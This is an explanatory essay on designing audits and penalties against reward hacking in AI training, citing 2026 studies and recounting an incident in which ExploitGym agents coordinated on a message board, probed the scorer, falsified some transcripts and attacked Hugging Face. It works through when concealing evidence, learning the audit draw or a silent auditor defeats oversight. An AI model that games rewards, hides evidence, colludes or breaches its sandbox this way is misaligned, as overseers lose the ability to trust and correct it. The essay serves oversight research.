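Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 1, and the developer audits 5% of answers, with a fine of 20 for each unit by which the gap between the two rewards exceeds a tolerance of 0.4. The answer then earns 1.90 + 0.05 − 0.60 = 1.35 on average. A developer who checked every answer could give this one 1.35 each time, and the average training step would be the same, but this would take 20 times as many checks.

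*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for training that compares each answer with the average for the same question. At any given point in training, the audit design affects the average step only through the product of each cheating answer's chance of being audited and the change in its reward if the audit catches it.

The formula also gives the model's gain from rent. If the proxy reward rises by one point and the gold reward doesn't change, the average reward changes by 1 − p while the rent is within the tolerance and by 1 − p − pF above it. In the example those figures are +0.95 and −0.05, so the model keeps almost all of the gain from rent within the tolerance and loses slightly on any rent beyond it.

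Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that trained behaviour followed the average reward. They simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict on whether each program cheated and flipping it at random some of the time. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model's behaviour after training matched that difference. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, probably because a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating each time, which a model can learn to exploit, while random mistakes give it nothing to exploit.

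### Models learn whatever the reward model pays for

Wang and colleagues trained small open models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against proxy reward models of similar size. They matched the two proxies for accuracy, so that each picked the better of two answers about 80% of the time. They calculated the gold reward by averaging the scores of two stronger 8-billion-parameter reward models. Because this gold reward is still a model estimate, they also had two judge models from another family compare answers directly. The judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of test pairs.

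All the scores are in standard deviations, which allows a direct comparison of proxy and gold. The researchers measured how much of the improvement was rent with a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward).

If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the apparent progress was rent. After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66 in the four pairings of model and reward model. In one run it was 0.07 at step 50. The gold reward then levelled off around step 370 while the proxy reward kept rising.

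Quality mostly levelled off rather than falling. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a training penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. With a weaker penalty, the gold reward peaked and then fell slightly.

The two reward models led to very different behaviour. The researchers asked about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist, and also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

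| Model | Trained against | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Not yet trained by reward | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | Not yet trained by reward | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident specifics, so models trained against it invented them. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, so models trained against it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Anyone who looked only at fabrication would have thought the Llama reward model was much safer.

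Agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion did not become more common, although such answers received a lot of unearned reward. Neither reward model detected the error, but neither gave higher scores for agreement, so training did not reinforce it. A reward model's blind spot does limited damage until the model also scores some behaviour within it more highly.

Better reward models reduced rent considerably. When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the capture index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. Using a reward model from the same family as the model it scored made little difference. It raised scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, but the scored model did not become better at exploiting the reward model.

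### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

The researchers then added audits to one pairing, a Qwen model trained against a Qwen reward model. They set the tolerance so that 10% of the starting model's answers exceeded it. In the main comparison they held p × F at 1, which kept the average fine for a given excess constant. Becker's theory predicts equal deterrence in that case. The outcome, chosen in advance, was how often the two judges preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's.

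| Audits | Fine F | Judges prefer final model | Capture index | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 | 1.90 |
| Random, 5%, no fine | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 | 1.73 |
| Targeted, 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 | 1.67 |
| Gold reward for every answer | – | 75.7% | −0.26 | 2.24 |

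Across the three random designs with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), so frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The 2% design halved the capture index but hardly improved the answers, so its main effect was to stop the model from collecting unearned reward.

Nearly all of the gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, which a straight line doesn't show. Going from 5% to 20% added half a point, less than the variation between runs at 5%. A developer could reasonably conclude that audits should not be very rare, but these results don't justify auditing four times as often as 5%.

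The gold reward also gives some reason for caution. It barely moved except when the model was audited at 20% or on every answer, even though audits put the gold reward into training, which should inflate it if anything. In the other designs, the evidence for better answers comes from the judges. The two judges separately gave the same result, which strengthens that evidence, but both are versions of the same model, Gemma 4.

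Two common fixes did worse than no audits. Penalising long answers lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and taking the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%. All the models trained in this study have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and nobody has repeated the audit comparison at a larger scale. However, three public series of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models examined in the same study did use more headings and lists after preference training, the habit with the most rent under the Qwen reward model.

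### Why equal average fines had unequal effects

Each training step used 512 answers, eight for each of 64 questions. The table shows how the audit draw affects a batch of this size. The last column gives the standard deviation of the fine on an answer one point over the tolerance. Because pF = 1, that fine averages 1 in every row and has variance (1 − p)/p.

| Audit rate | Fine F | Audits per step | Groups of eight with at least one audit | Spread of the fine |
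|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 10 | 15% | 7.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 26 | 34% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 102 | 83% | 2.0 |

At the start of training, only one answer in ten exceeds the tolerance, so the 2% design fines about one answer per step and the 20% design fines about ten.

The algorithm compares each answer with the average of the other seven answers to the same question, so auditing one answer also changes how the others are rewarded. If an answer is half a point over the tolerance, an audit at a 2% rate deducts 25 points from it. This lowers the comparison average for each of the other seven by about 3.6 points, which improves their relative scores by the same amount, even for answers with just as much rent. At a 20% rate, the same audit deducts 2.5 points and raises the others' relative scores by less than 0.4. At the 2% rate, 85% of groups have no audited answers, and in those groups training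 rewards rent in full.

These errors cancel over enough steps, but a real run has limited steps, and each one changes the model. Wang and colleagues found that the most negative adjustment to a single answer was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. They think part of the difference arose because a few heavily fined answers dominated the updates.

The average reward also differs slightly between the two designs, even though the average fine is the same. An audit replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward as well, and this happens ten times as often at 20% as at 2%. With pF fixed at 1, each extra point of rent above the tolerance lowers the average reward by p, which is 0.02 in one design and 0.20 in the other. The 20% design would therefore discourage rent more even without any noise.

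To see how much the gold reward contributed, the researchers ran audits at 5% with no fine. This raised the win rate by 1.4 points over no audits, and adding the fine brought the total gain to 4.3 points, so the fine seems to account for most of the gain at that rate. They ran no such control at 20%, where the gold reward has four times the weight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the steadier signal from that of the additional gold reward.

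Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of randomness. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles where it could cheat by changing the target. One version audited every passing answer. Another audited a random 28% of groups and scaled up the corrections so that the average training step from any given batch matched that of a full audit. Both reduced cheating to about 2% or less, but the model with random audits solved roughly ten percentage points fewer new puzzles. In a single run, spreading the audits differently recovered most of the loss. The loss therefore came from the random draws and how the method allocated them, although the researchers have not worked out which part of the randomness was harmful.

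Milder randomness seems to do less harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models pass-or-fail grading with random mistakes and concludes that they slow learning without reversing it, as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to program and found that random grading errors at rates of up to 20% lowered performance by about one percentage point or less, though their intervals allow larger losses. But a grading mistake can shift a score only by the difference between a pass and a fail, whereas a fine of 50 per point can shift it much further.

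Some training methods limit extreme scores by dividing each group's scores by their spread, which also limits the effect of a large penalty. Li and colleagues give the example of a group of eight answers, four of them cheats and four honest failures, where an audit catches one cheat and penalizes it heavily. After the division, the caught answer gets −2.42, which is close to the lowest possible value for a group that size, so a larger penalty would barely lower it. The three uncaught cheats get +0.59 each, so training keeps making them more likely.

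### Choosing which answers to audit

Wang and colleagues also tested targeted audits. They audited an answer whenever the Qwen reward model's score exceeded the Llama reward model's by more than a fixed amount. Large disagreements are a sensible place to look for unearned reward, since the two models overrate different things.

The targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial design, 73.1%. The researchers had set the threshold to catch 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% because the reward models disagreed more often as the model changed. Random audits at 5% were about as efficient, and the number of audits was predictable. They raised the win rate by 0.28 percentage points per thousand audits, compared with 0.26 for targeted audits. The difference between the final win rates was 2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3.

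A model can also learn to stay just below a fixed audit threshold. The researchers looked for bunching there, as economists do with taxpayers, and found 3.7% more answers just under the threshold than a smooth curve predicted. Under random audits, which served as a placebo because they have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The difference of 3.6 points has an interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it could be chance. If the model was avoiding audits, it did so only close to the threshold, since the overall audit rate went up.

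In Li and colleagues' programming experiment, the effect of audits depended on which answers were audited. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each problem and could pass by supplying its own test function. About a quarter of its answers cheated at the start. Without audits, that share reached 53% by the last ten of 40 training steps. Auditing a random third of the passing answers left it at 46% to 56%. Keeping the same penalty and audit rate but starting with the problems that had the fewest passing answers brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps. This also took half as many checks, because there were soon fewer passing answers to audit.

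The random audits seem to have failed because cheating still earned about as much reward as honest work overall, and more on hard problems. A passing answer earned 3.5, a failing one 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. At an audit rate of 33%, cheating earned about 1.5 on average. An honest attempt earned the same average if it succeeded about a third of the time, and Wong and colleagues put the success rate in the same environment at roughly 35% when cheating emerges. Random audits would have had to cover half the passing answers to reduce the average reward for cheating to that of a failing answer.

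Targeted checks help because the same cheat gains more in some groups of answers than in others. In this experiment, which also divided scores by their spread, a cheat scored 3.75 when it was the only passing answer among 16, but 0.56 when it was one of 12 passing answers. Checking the first therefore reverses a much stronger push toward cheating. Targeted checks also caught a cheat 55% to 63% of the time early in training, compared with 44% to 46% for checks on random groups.

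The penalty mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. When a caught cheat only received the score for failing, auditing the same low-passing groups left cheating at 46%. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat and the audit catches them all, all 16 answers get the same score and the group provides no training signal. Cheats in other groups still earn their reward. Even when every passing answer was audited, 1% to 21% of answers were still cheats under this penalty, whereas the negative score eliminated cheating.

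A heavier penalty did not reliably make up for too few audits. Targeted audits at a 10% rate failed with the usual penalty of −2.5. Raising the penalty to −11.5 cut cheating to 2% after about 20 steps, but cheating was back at 10% by step 40 and reached 45% when the researchers continued the run. This was only one run, but a developer who stopped it at step 20 would have concluded that the heavier penalty worked.

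Other experiments worked with fewer audits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace strings of digits, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the passing answers raised correctness to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% reached with full audits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model graded answers without knowing the solutions. Revealing the true answer in 1% of cases prevented most of the late decline in accuracy.

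Besides fines, Moya and colleagues' method used the audited answers to work out which parameter changes would make cheating less likely, and kept only the part of each change that left the overall pass rate growing as before. Moya and colleagues also prove that some outside check is necessary. If a grader accepts both right and wrong answers, the training record is the same whichever accepted answers are wrong, so no analysis of that record alone can guarantee less cheating without losing correct answers.

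The audit rate a developer needs can also change during training, as the model gets better at the exploit or at honest work.

### When the auditor learns too

In the experiments so far, a fixed rule decided which answers to check, and the grader never changed. Such a system keeps checking after violations have become rare, which the fish inspector had promised to do but found hard. If the auditors are themselves models trained by reward, they may stop checking at that point.

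Agarwal and colleagues studied a pair of models, a solver that answers and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answer. Suppose a share a of the answers is good. The auditor earns c for catching a bad answer, loses m for challenging a good one and pays k for each audit. If it can't tell in advance which answers are bad, an audit earns it on average

(1 − a)c − am − k.

With m at 1 and k at 0.1, if half the answers are good, the auditor gains from auditing when the reward for a catch is above 1.2. That threshold rises to 10 when 90% of answers are good and to 109 when 99% are. An auditor that can spot suspicious answers needs a smaller reward, but it still gains less from auditing as the solver's behavior improves.

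The experiment used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter programming model, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined. The auditor then either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or declined. Training alternated between the two over 80 rounds. The solver's program also had to pass a set of reference tests, which established whether it was correct.

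With one reasonable-looking set of rewards held fixed, the auditor was declining to challenge the solver 99.7% of the time by round 46, so nearly all the solver's mistakes got through. Training had started to make correct programs more common, and under those rewards the auditor had too little incentive to keep searching for wrong ones.

The alternative was to change the rewards after each round. A controller measured how well the pair did on separate tasks and chose the next set of rewards from eight options, favouring those that had worked well recently but still trying the others. Some options rewarded the auditor more for catching bugs or penalised it for missing them, and others changed the solver's rewards. Under the controller, wrong programs fell from 62% of the solver's responses to 29%. They stayed near 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone.

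Part of that fall came from declining to answer, but the solver chose fairly well when to decline. When forced to attempt every task, it failed 86% of those it had declined and 58% overall. On a different set of programming problems, it again submitted fewer wrong programs than the model trained with simple fixed rewards (57% compared with 84%), but it solved fewer problems in total because it declined so many.

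These results show that an auditor can stop working, but they give weaker evidence about what prevents it. Each method had only one main training run. In one of the fixed designs, the auditor stayed active but the solver made as many mistakes as before, so an active auditor isn't enough. The fixed designs also never changed their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the controller's choices mattered or whether any regular change would have helped. By the end, the controller rated all eight options almost equally. It also relied on reference tests to measure success, which developers won't have for many of the tasks where they most need an auditor.

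For those tasks, Agarwal and colleagues propose a random audit of the auditor. A more expensive judge, perhaps a person, would review every answer the auditor challenges and a random share of those it lets through. That share would be drawn after the solver and auditor had both acted, and both could be penalized for a missed error. The auditor could then no longer hide the solver's mistakes by never challenging anything.

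Rare violations weaken this remedy too. If 1% of answers are bad and the judge reviews 10% of the unchallenged ones, a silent auditor is caught about once in 1,000 answers. The penalty for a miss would have to be very large to matter, and the training signal would be noisy, as it is with any rare, severe penalty. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by the economist David Rahman, who showed that an organisation can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. Planted errors would give the auditor something to catch even when the solver behaved well, provided that the auditor couldn't tell them from real errors.

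## What if the agent can hide the evidence or find out when it will be audited?

The fish vendors in Chile weakened inspections by hiding their hake and learning which days and markets the inspectors favoured. An AI agent that can edit files, run commands and read about its own evaluation has similar options.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) work out when random audits still deter an agent that can hide evidence of a violation. Agents may differ in how much they gain from a violation and how easily they can hide it. Rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out before it acts whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

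### Paying to avoid detection

In Becker's theory, an offender chooses only whether to offend. In 1990 the economist Arun Malik let the offender also choose how much to spend on lowering the chance of detection. Higher fines give offenders more reason to spend, so the highest possible fine is not always the best one. Economists call this spending "costly avoidance", but here the term means concealment, not avoidance in Kane's sense.

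Gans and Holden apply the idea to a developer, who has more control than a court. The developer writes the training objective, including the size of the penalties, but still has to act on records that the agent may be able to alter.

In the programming example, honest work earns 0.6 on average and the shortcut earns 1, or a fine of F instead if an audit detects it. Now let the agent spend c on concealment, so that an audit, which takes place with probability p, detects the shortcut only with probability d. The shortcut then earns an average of

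1 − c − pd(1 + F),

and audits deter it when

p(1 + F) ≥ (0.4 − c)/d.

| Concealment | Cost c | Audits that still detect the shortcut (d) | Value of p(1 + F) that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Light | 0.1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Heavy | 0.2 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Cheap erasure | 0.3 | 0% | None is enough |
| Expensive erasure | 0.5 | 0% | Any |

The agent will use whichever method suits it best, so the overseer has to meet the highest figure among the methods available, which Gans and Holden call the deterrence threshold. If the agent can conceal lightly or heavily but can't erase anything, the threshold is 2.0. An overseer who audits 5% of the work then needs a fine of 39 instead of 7. Forfeiture no longer works, because the agent earns 0.7 from heavy concealment even if the overseer audits everything.

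When erasing the evidence uses up little reward, the agent also earns 0.7, whatever the values of p and F. These values make no difference whenever erasure uses up less than 0.4, the extra reward from the shortcut. The overseer then has to protect the records, make erasure use up more reward, or reduce what the agent gains by cheating.

The cost of concealment, c, could be close to zero for an AI agent unless the scoring penalizes the time spent. A firm that hides something pays its own staff to do it, whereas an agent uses the developer's computers. Gans and Holden point out that even hours of this need not cost the agent anything.

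The auditor also has to be able to interpret the evidence that survives. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had AI models review transcripts that people had already labelled. The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do, while wrongly flagging 5% of the good transcripts. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to underperform, so these figures are weak evidence of how well auditors would catch agents that have learned to hide from a particular auditor.

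False alarms matter more as fines rise. With 5% audits, a fine of 39 and a 5% false alarm rate, an honest agent loses about 0.1 on average. That makes cheating more attractive, and the fine needed to deter heavily concealed cheating roughly doubles, to 79. If concealment lowered detection to the false alarm rate, no fine would deter cheating, because the auditor would punish honest and dishonest work equally often. Large penalties therefore make up for poor evidence less well than the basic formula suggests.

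### Why more audits can mean fewer catches

Stronger auditing leads some agents to stop and gives the rest more reason to hide the evidence. Suppose there are 100 agents and the fine is 1. Fifty can't conceal anything, and the other 50 can use the heavy concealment in the table.

At a 10% audit rate, an open shortcut earns 0.80 and a hidden one earns 0.78, so agents have no reason to hide it. At 20%, an open shortcut earns 0.60, no more than honest work, but a hidden one still earns 0.76. Agents that can hide the shortcut start doing so, and the rest stop taking it.

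| | 10% audits | 20% audits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents taking the shortcut | 100 | 50 |
| Agents caught, on average | 10 | 1 |
| Violators estimated from catches | 100 | 5 |

The last row divides the number of catches by the audit rate, as an overseer might if they assumed every audit was reliable. Doubling the audits led half the agents to stop cheating, but this overseer would conclude that only 5 were still cheating when 50 were.

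The catch rate falls only when the extra concealment reduces detection by more than the extra audits increase it. Gans and Holden cite a related model by Eric Langlais, in which a tougher policy can produce fewer arrests while more people commit crimes. They add that an agent that keeps violating the rules may do more harm to outsiders under stronger auditing, because hiding the evidence can itself cause damage.

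There is some evidence that AI agents learn to evade audits. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which AI research agents received feedback after a reviewer caught them cheating, and then evaded the next review more often.

### When the agent can learn the draw

Suppose now that the agent can't hide anything but can pay k to find out whether an audit is coming. If it is, the agent works honestly and earns 0.6 on average. If not, it takes the shortcut and earns 1. The whole plan earns

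0.6 + 0.4(1 − p) − k.

Honest work is at least as good when

p ≥ 1 − k/0.4.

The fine has disappeared from the formula, because an agent that knows the draw never takes the shortcut when someone is checking.

| Cost of learning the draw (k) | Audit probability needed, whatever the fine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.40 or more | No minimum |

An overseer who uses 5% audits and a fine of 7 is safe only if finding out whether an audit is coming costs the agent at least 0.38, nearly the whole gain from cheating. Gans and Holden conclude that rare, severe audits are the most exposed to this kind of spying. Rare audits leave many cases unchecked, so the agent has more to gain from finding out which they are.

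A leak also makes the audit statistics unreliable. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that the audited cases then look clean and that auditing more often doesn't restore a valid estimate. The simplest protection is to choose which actions to audit only after they are final, as Agarwal and colleagues propose for reviews of their auditor model, so that there is nothing to learn in advance. But if an action has already done harm by then, the check comes too late to stop it and can only deter.

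A developer can also choose randomly between evaluators. Suppose honest work scores 0.6 under either of two evaluators, while the shortcut scores 1 under the usual one and 0 under a strict one used a fifth of the time. The shortcut averages 0.8, so training on average reward favours it. Training that penalises variable scores heavily enough would favour honest work. According to Gans and Holden, this can work only if the shortcut scores worse than honest work under the strict evaluator, after allowing for concealment and what the agent gives up to conceal. The approach also tends to increase concealment.

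### When there is no honest way to succeed

Some tasks are impossible to do as instructed, and on these, honest work and stopping both earn nothing. If the only sanction is forfeiting the reward, and an unauthorized attempt doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward, the attempt earns 1 if undetected and 0 if detected. It is therefore better than stopping unless detection is certain, when both earn 0.

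Giving credit for stopping changes this comparison. If we ignore concealment, the credit must be at least 1 − p(1 + F), which is the average reward for an attempt that always produces a passing result.

| Audit probability p | Fine F | Average reward for the attempt, and smallest credit that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0 |

The settings in the second and third rows are barely strong enough to deter the shortcut on ordinary tasks. On an impossible task, they leave attempting the shortcut worth 0.6, because the agent has no honest reward to lose. Oversight tuned on solvable tasks will therefore be too weak for impossible ones.

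A smaller credit is enough if the attempt is unlikely to succeed. An attempt that works one time in ten earns at most 0.1 on average, so a credit of 0.1 deters it without any audits. With no credit, even an attempt with a very small chance of success is worth making.

Gans and Holden cite work by Jacob Nussim and Avraham Tabbach showing that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and efforts to escape detection. But a higher fine encourages those who still offend to hide more.

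Rewarding an agent for stopping may also lead it to stop on tasks it could have done. If stopping always earns 0.6, the agent does better to give up on any task where honest work succeeds less than 60% of the time. The problem is worse if the agent can erase the evidence by giving up 0.3 of its reward. The attempt then earns 0.7 whatever the audit rate, so the credit for stopping has to be at least 0.7, which is more than honest work earns on an average solvable task. The solver that Agarwal and colleagues trained did sometimes decline tasks it could have done.

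A developer can limit this by giving the reward only when the task really is impossible. Someone must then know which tasks are impossible, at least for a sample large enough to train on.

An agent that has already broken a rule also needs a reason to stop. With 5% audits and a fine of 7, keeping quiet about a shortcut is worth 0.6 to the agent, while confessing is worth nothing even if the overseer waives the fine. Leniency makes confession more attractive, but it can do the same for the first violation, and sometimes no single fine can both deter the violation and encourage confession. Gans and Holden suggest a separate penalty for continuing after the violation. In this example it would have to be at least 19, and it would work only if the agent couldn't easily continue without leaving evidence.

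### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a specific weakness in a piece of software and submit a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

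Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the flags without doing the tasks, so they didn't need the attack to get the right answers. But according to their instructions, other approaches would fail, and the published paper on ExploitGym describes a judge that checks how an agent obtained its flag. Many agents therefore expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them.

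OpenAI's own grader did not make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to make their records look legitimate. METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

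Two of Gans and Holden's three conditions failed. One was the size of the sanction, since the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which is forfeiture. Some agents had seen a flag early on and believed their transcripts already disqualified them. They called themselves "poisoned", and other agents recruited them for experiments that might ruin a run, reasoning that the poisoned agents had no score left to lose.

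Many of the tasks also had no honest solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% cannot be solved using the intended weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from that group. An agent that stopped got no credit, so an unauthorized attempt could raise its score but not lower it.

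Gans and Holden see the timing of the draw as the second failure. OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, which made it worth learning about. This fits their theory less neatly than the sanction does, because OpenAI was not running random audits and the agents were mostly trying to discover the content of a fixed rule. The incident shows how far agents may go to learn how they are scored, but it doesn't test what happens when they learn which cases an auditor will check.

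The evidence was more reliable. Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, but the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no agent that had altered the earlier parts of its transcript by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. METR can't rule out subtler changes, partly because AI tools did most of the reading. Agents also gained more access to OpenAI's systems after that date, so the records may have been less secure than they seemed.

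Evidence that survives is useful only if someone examines it in time. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced several reforms in August, and they address some of the failed conditions more directly than others.

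| Condition | In July 2026 | Reforms announced in August |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence survives concealment | Mostly held | Wider monitoring of reasoning, stronger isolation |
| The draw can't be learned in advance | Fixed grader was worth studying | Tighter network controls, but no random draw |
| The sanction can exceed forfeiture | Agents expected only disqualification | No larger penalty announced |
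| Stopping earns something | No credit | Graders reward safe stopping and reports of broken tasks |

Rewarding an agent for stopping is the closest match to the theory. OpenAI's graders are meant to reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The agent must be correct so that it isn't rewarded for giving up on tasks it could do.

Monitoring is an alternative to rare audits. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. If the monitor covers every run, there are no unchecked runs for an agent to predict, though it may still learn what the monitor misses. METR found that agents made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Agents could start to disguise it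 if training penalises what the monitor finds.

For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing limits the damage even if it deters nothing. It may be more dependable than deterrence because it doesn't require the agent to respond to a penalty as the theory predicts.

Some of what happened is also hard to explain by scores alone. Agents gave up their own chances to gather information for others. Some refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT.

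OpenAI also found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe systems, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The agents may therefore have had this habit before the evaluation began. A better scoring rule for one evaluation might not have removed it, whatever the agents believed about the penalties.

### A crowd of agents and a belief about the grader

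In Gans and Holden's basic model, one agent faces one overseer. Graber treats the same incident as a mean-field game, in which each member of a large population responds to the population's overall behavior but has little effect on it individually. Each agent decides whether and when to attack.

Let π be an agent's confidence that the grader checks how it got the flag. Let r stand for how easily an attack could lead to a way of altering the record, and η for the risk that the attack will end the agent's run. In Graber's model, attacking can pay only if

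πr > (1 − π)η.

The left side grows with π because an agent that expects no check can simply submit the flag. The right side shrinks because an agent that expects disqualification has less to lose, much like the "poisoned" agents. Rearranging gives the confidence above which an attack can pay:

π** = η/(η + r).

With η set at 1, the threshold changes with r as follows.

| How easily an attack can alter the record (r) | Confidence needed before attacking can pay |
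|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0 | No confidence below 100% is enough |

When nobody can alter the record, an agent that has some doubt about the check and sees some risk in attacking does not attack, whatever its other characteristics. Graber therefore recommends making the record unalterable as the main remedy.

The formula also implies that telling agents nobody will check would remove the reason to attack. But this would let every agent pass with a flag it hadn't earned, and Graber considers it a poor policy. Announcing a check raises π, so it could encourage attacks unless the record is also out of reach.

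Protected records therefore come first in both models. Their policies on secrecy are also compatible, although Gans and Holden rely on a random draw and Graber argues that this incident calls for publishing the rule instead of randomizing. A developer can tell agents exactly what an auditor looks for and what the penalty is, and keep secret only which cases the auditor will check.

In Graber's model, one agent's public discovery can lead others to attack. Most of the active agents on the board joined the attack within a day. Graber attributes this surge to public discoveries, each of which lowered the confidence agents needed for attacking to be worthwhile. The surge looks like a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives the next customer more reason to withdraw, but in the basic model each new attacker makes waiting more attractive by raising the chance that someone will find a method everyone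 can use. In Gans and Holden's terms, one agent's discovery can make concealment easier for hundreds of others, so an overseer who tests agents separately may set the audit rate too low.

Graber's model only partly fits the record. The first version reproduced how many agents took part and when the surge began, but missed the long plateau beforehand, the level of activity afterwards and which agents attacked. Graber then added features to account for these misses, including differences in what agents believed. The model still can't explain the discoveries, which came from a small number of coordinating agents.

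Graber says that one worked example can show only that the method is feasible. Gans and Holden's account has the same limitation, because they identified the failed conditions after the incident and have no comparable case in which those conditions held. Training may also have made these agents unusually persistent, which would be a simpler explanation than either of these. A direct test would be to give the same agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment and change one condition at a time, starting with whether the agents get credit for stopping.

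## Can tests be kept secret from firms and from deployed models?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to learn how a grader worked. An overseer can try to prevent this by hiding what a test measures, as the US Federal Reserve did for years with the models it uses to examine large banks. It can also hide that a test is taking place, as the mystery shoppers in Chile did. The second method fails if the agent can recognise a test, as the software in Volkswagen's cars could from a few sensor readings.

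### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Regulators used to approve new cars based on a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected this test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs. Together, these inputs closely matched the conditions of the federal test.

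Volkswagen's software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them in normal driving. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, some of the cars then emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. About 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had such software, which the Clean Air Act bans as a "defeat device". Volkswagen was therefore breaking the rule and hiding the violation, whereas a factory that shifts its pollution to unmonitored days may be breaking no rule.

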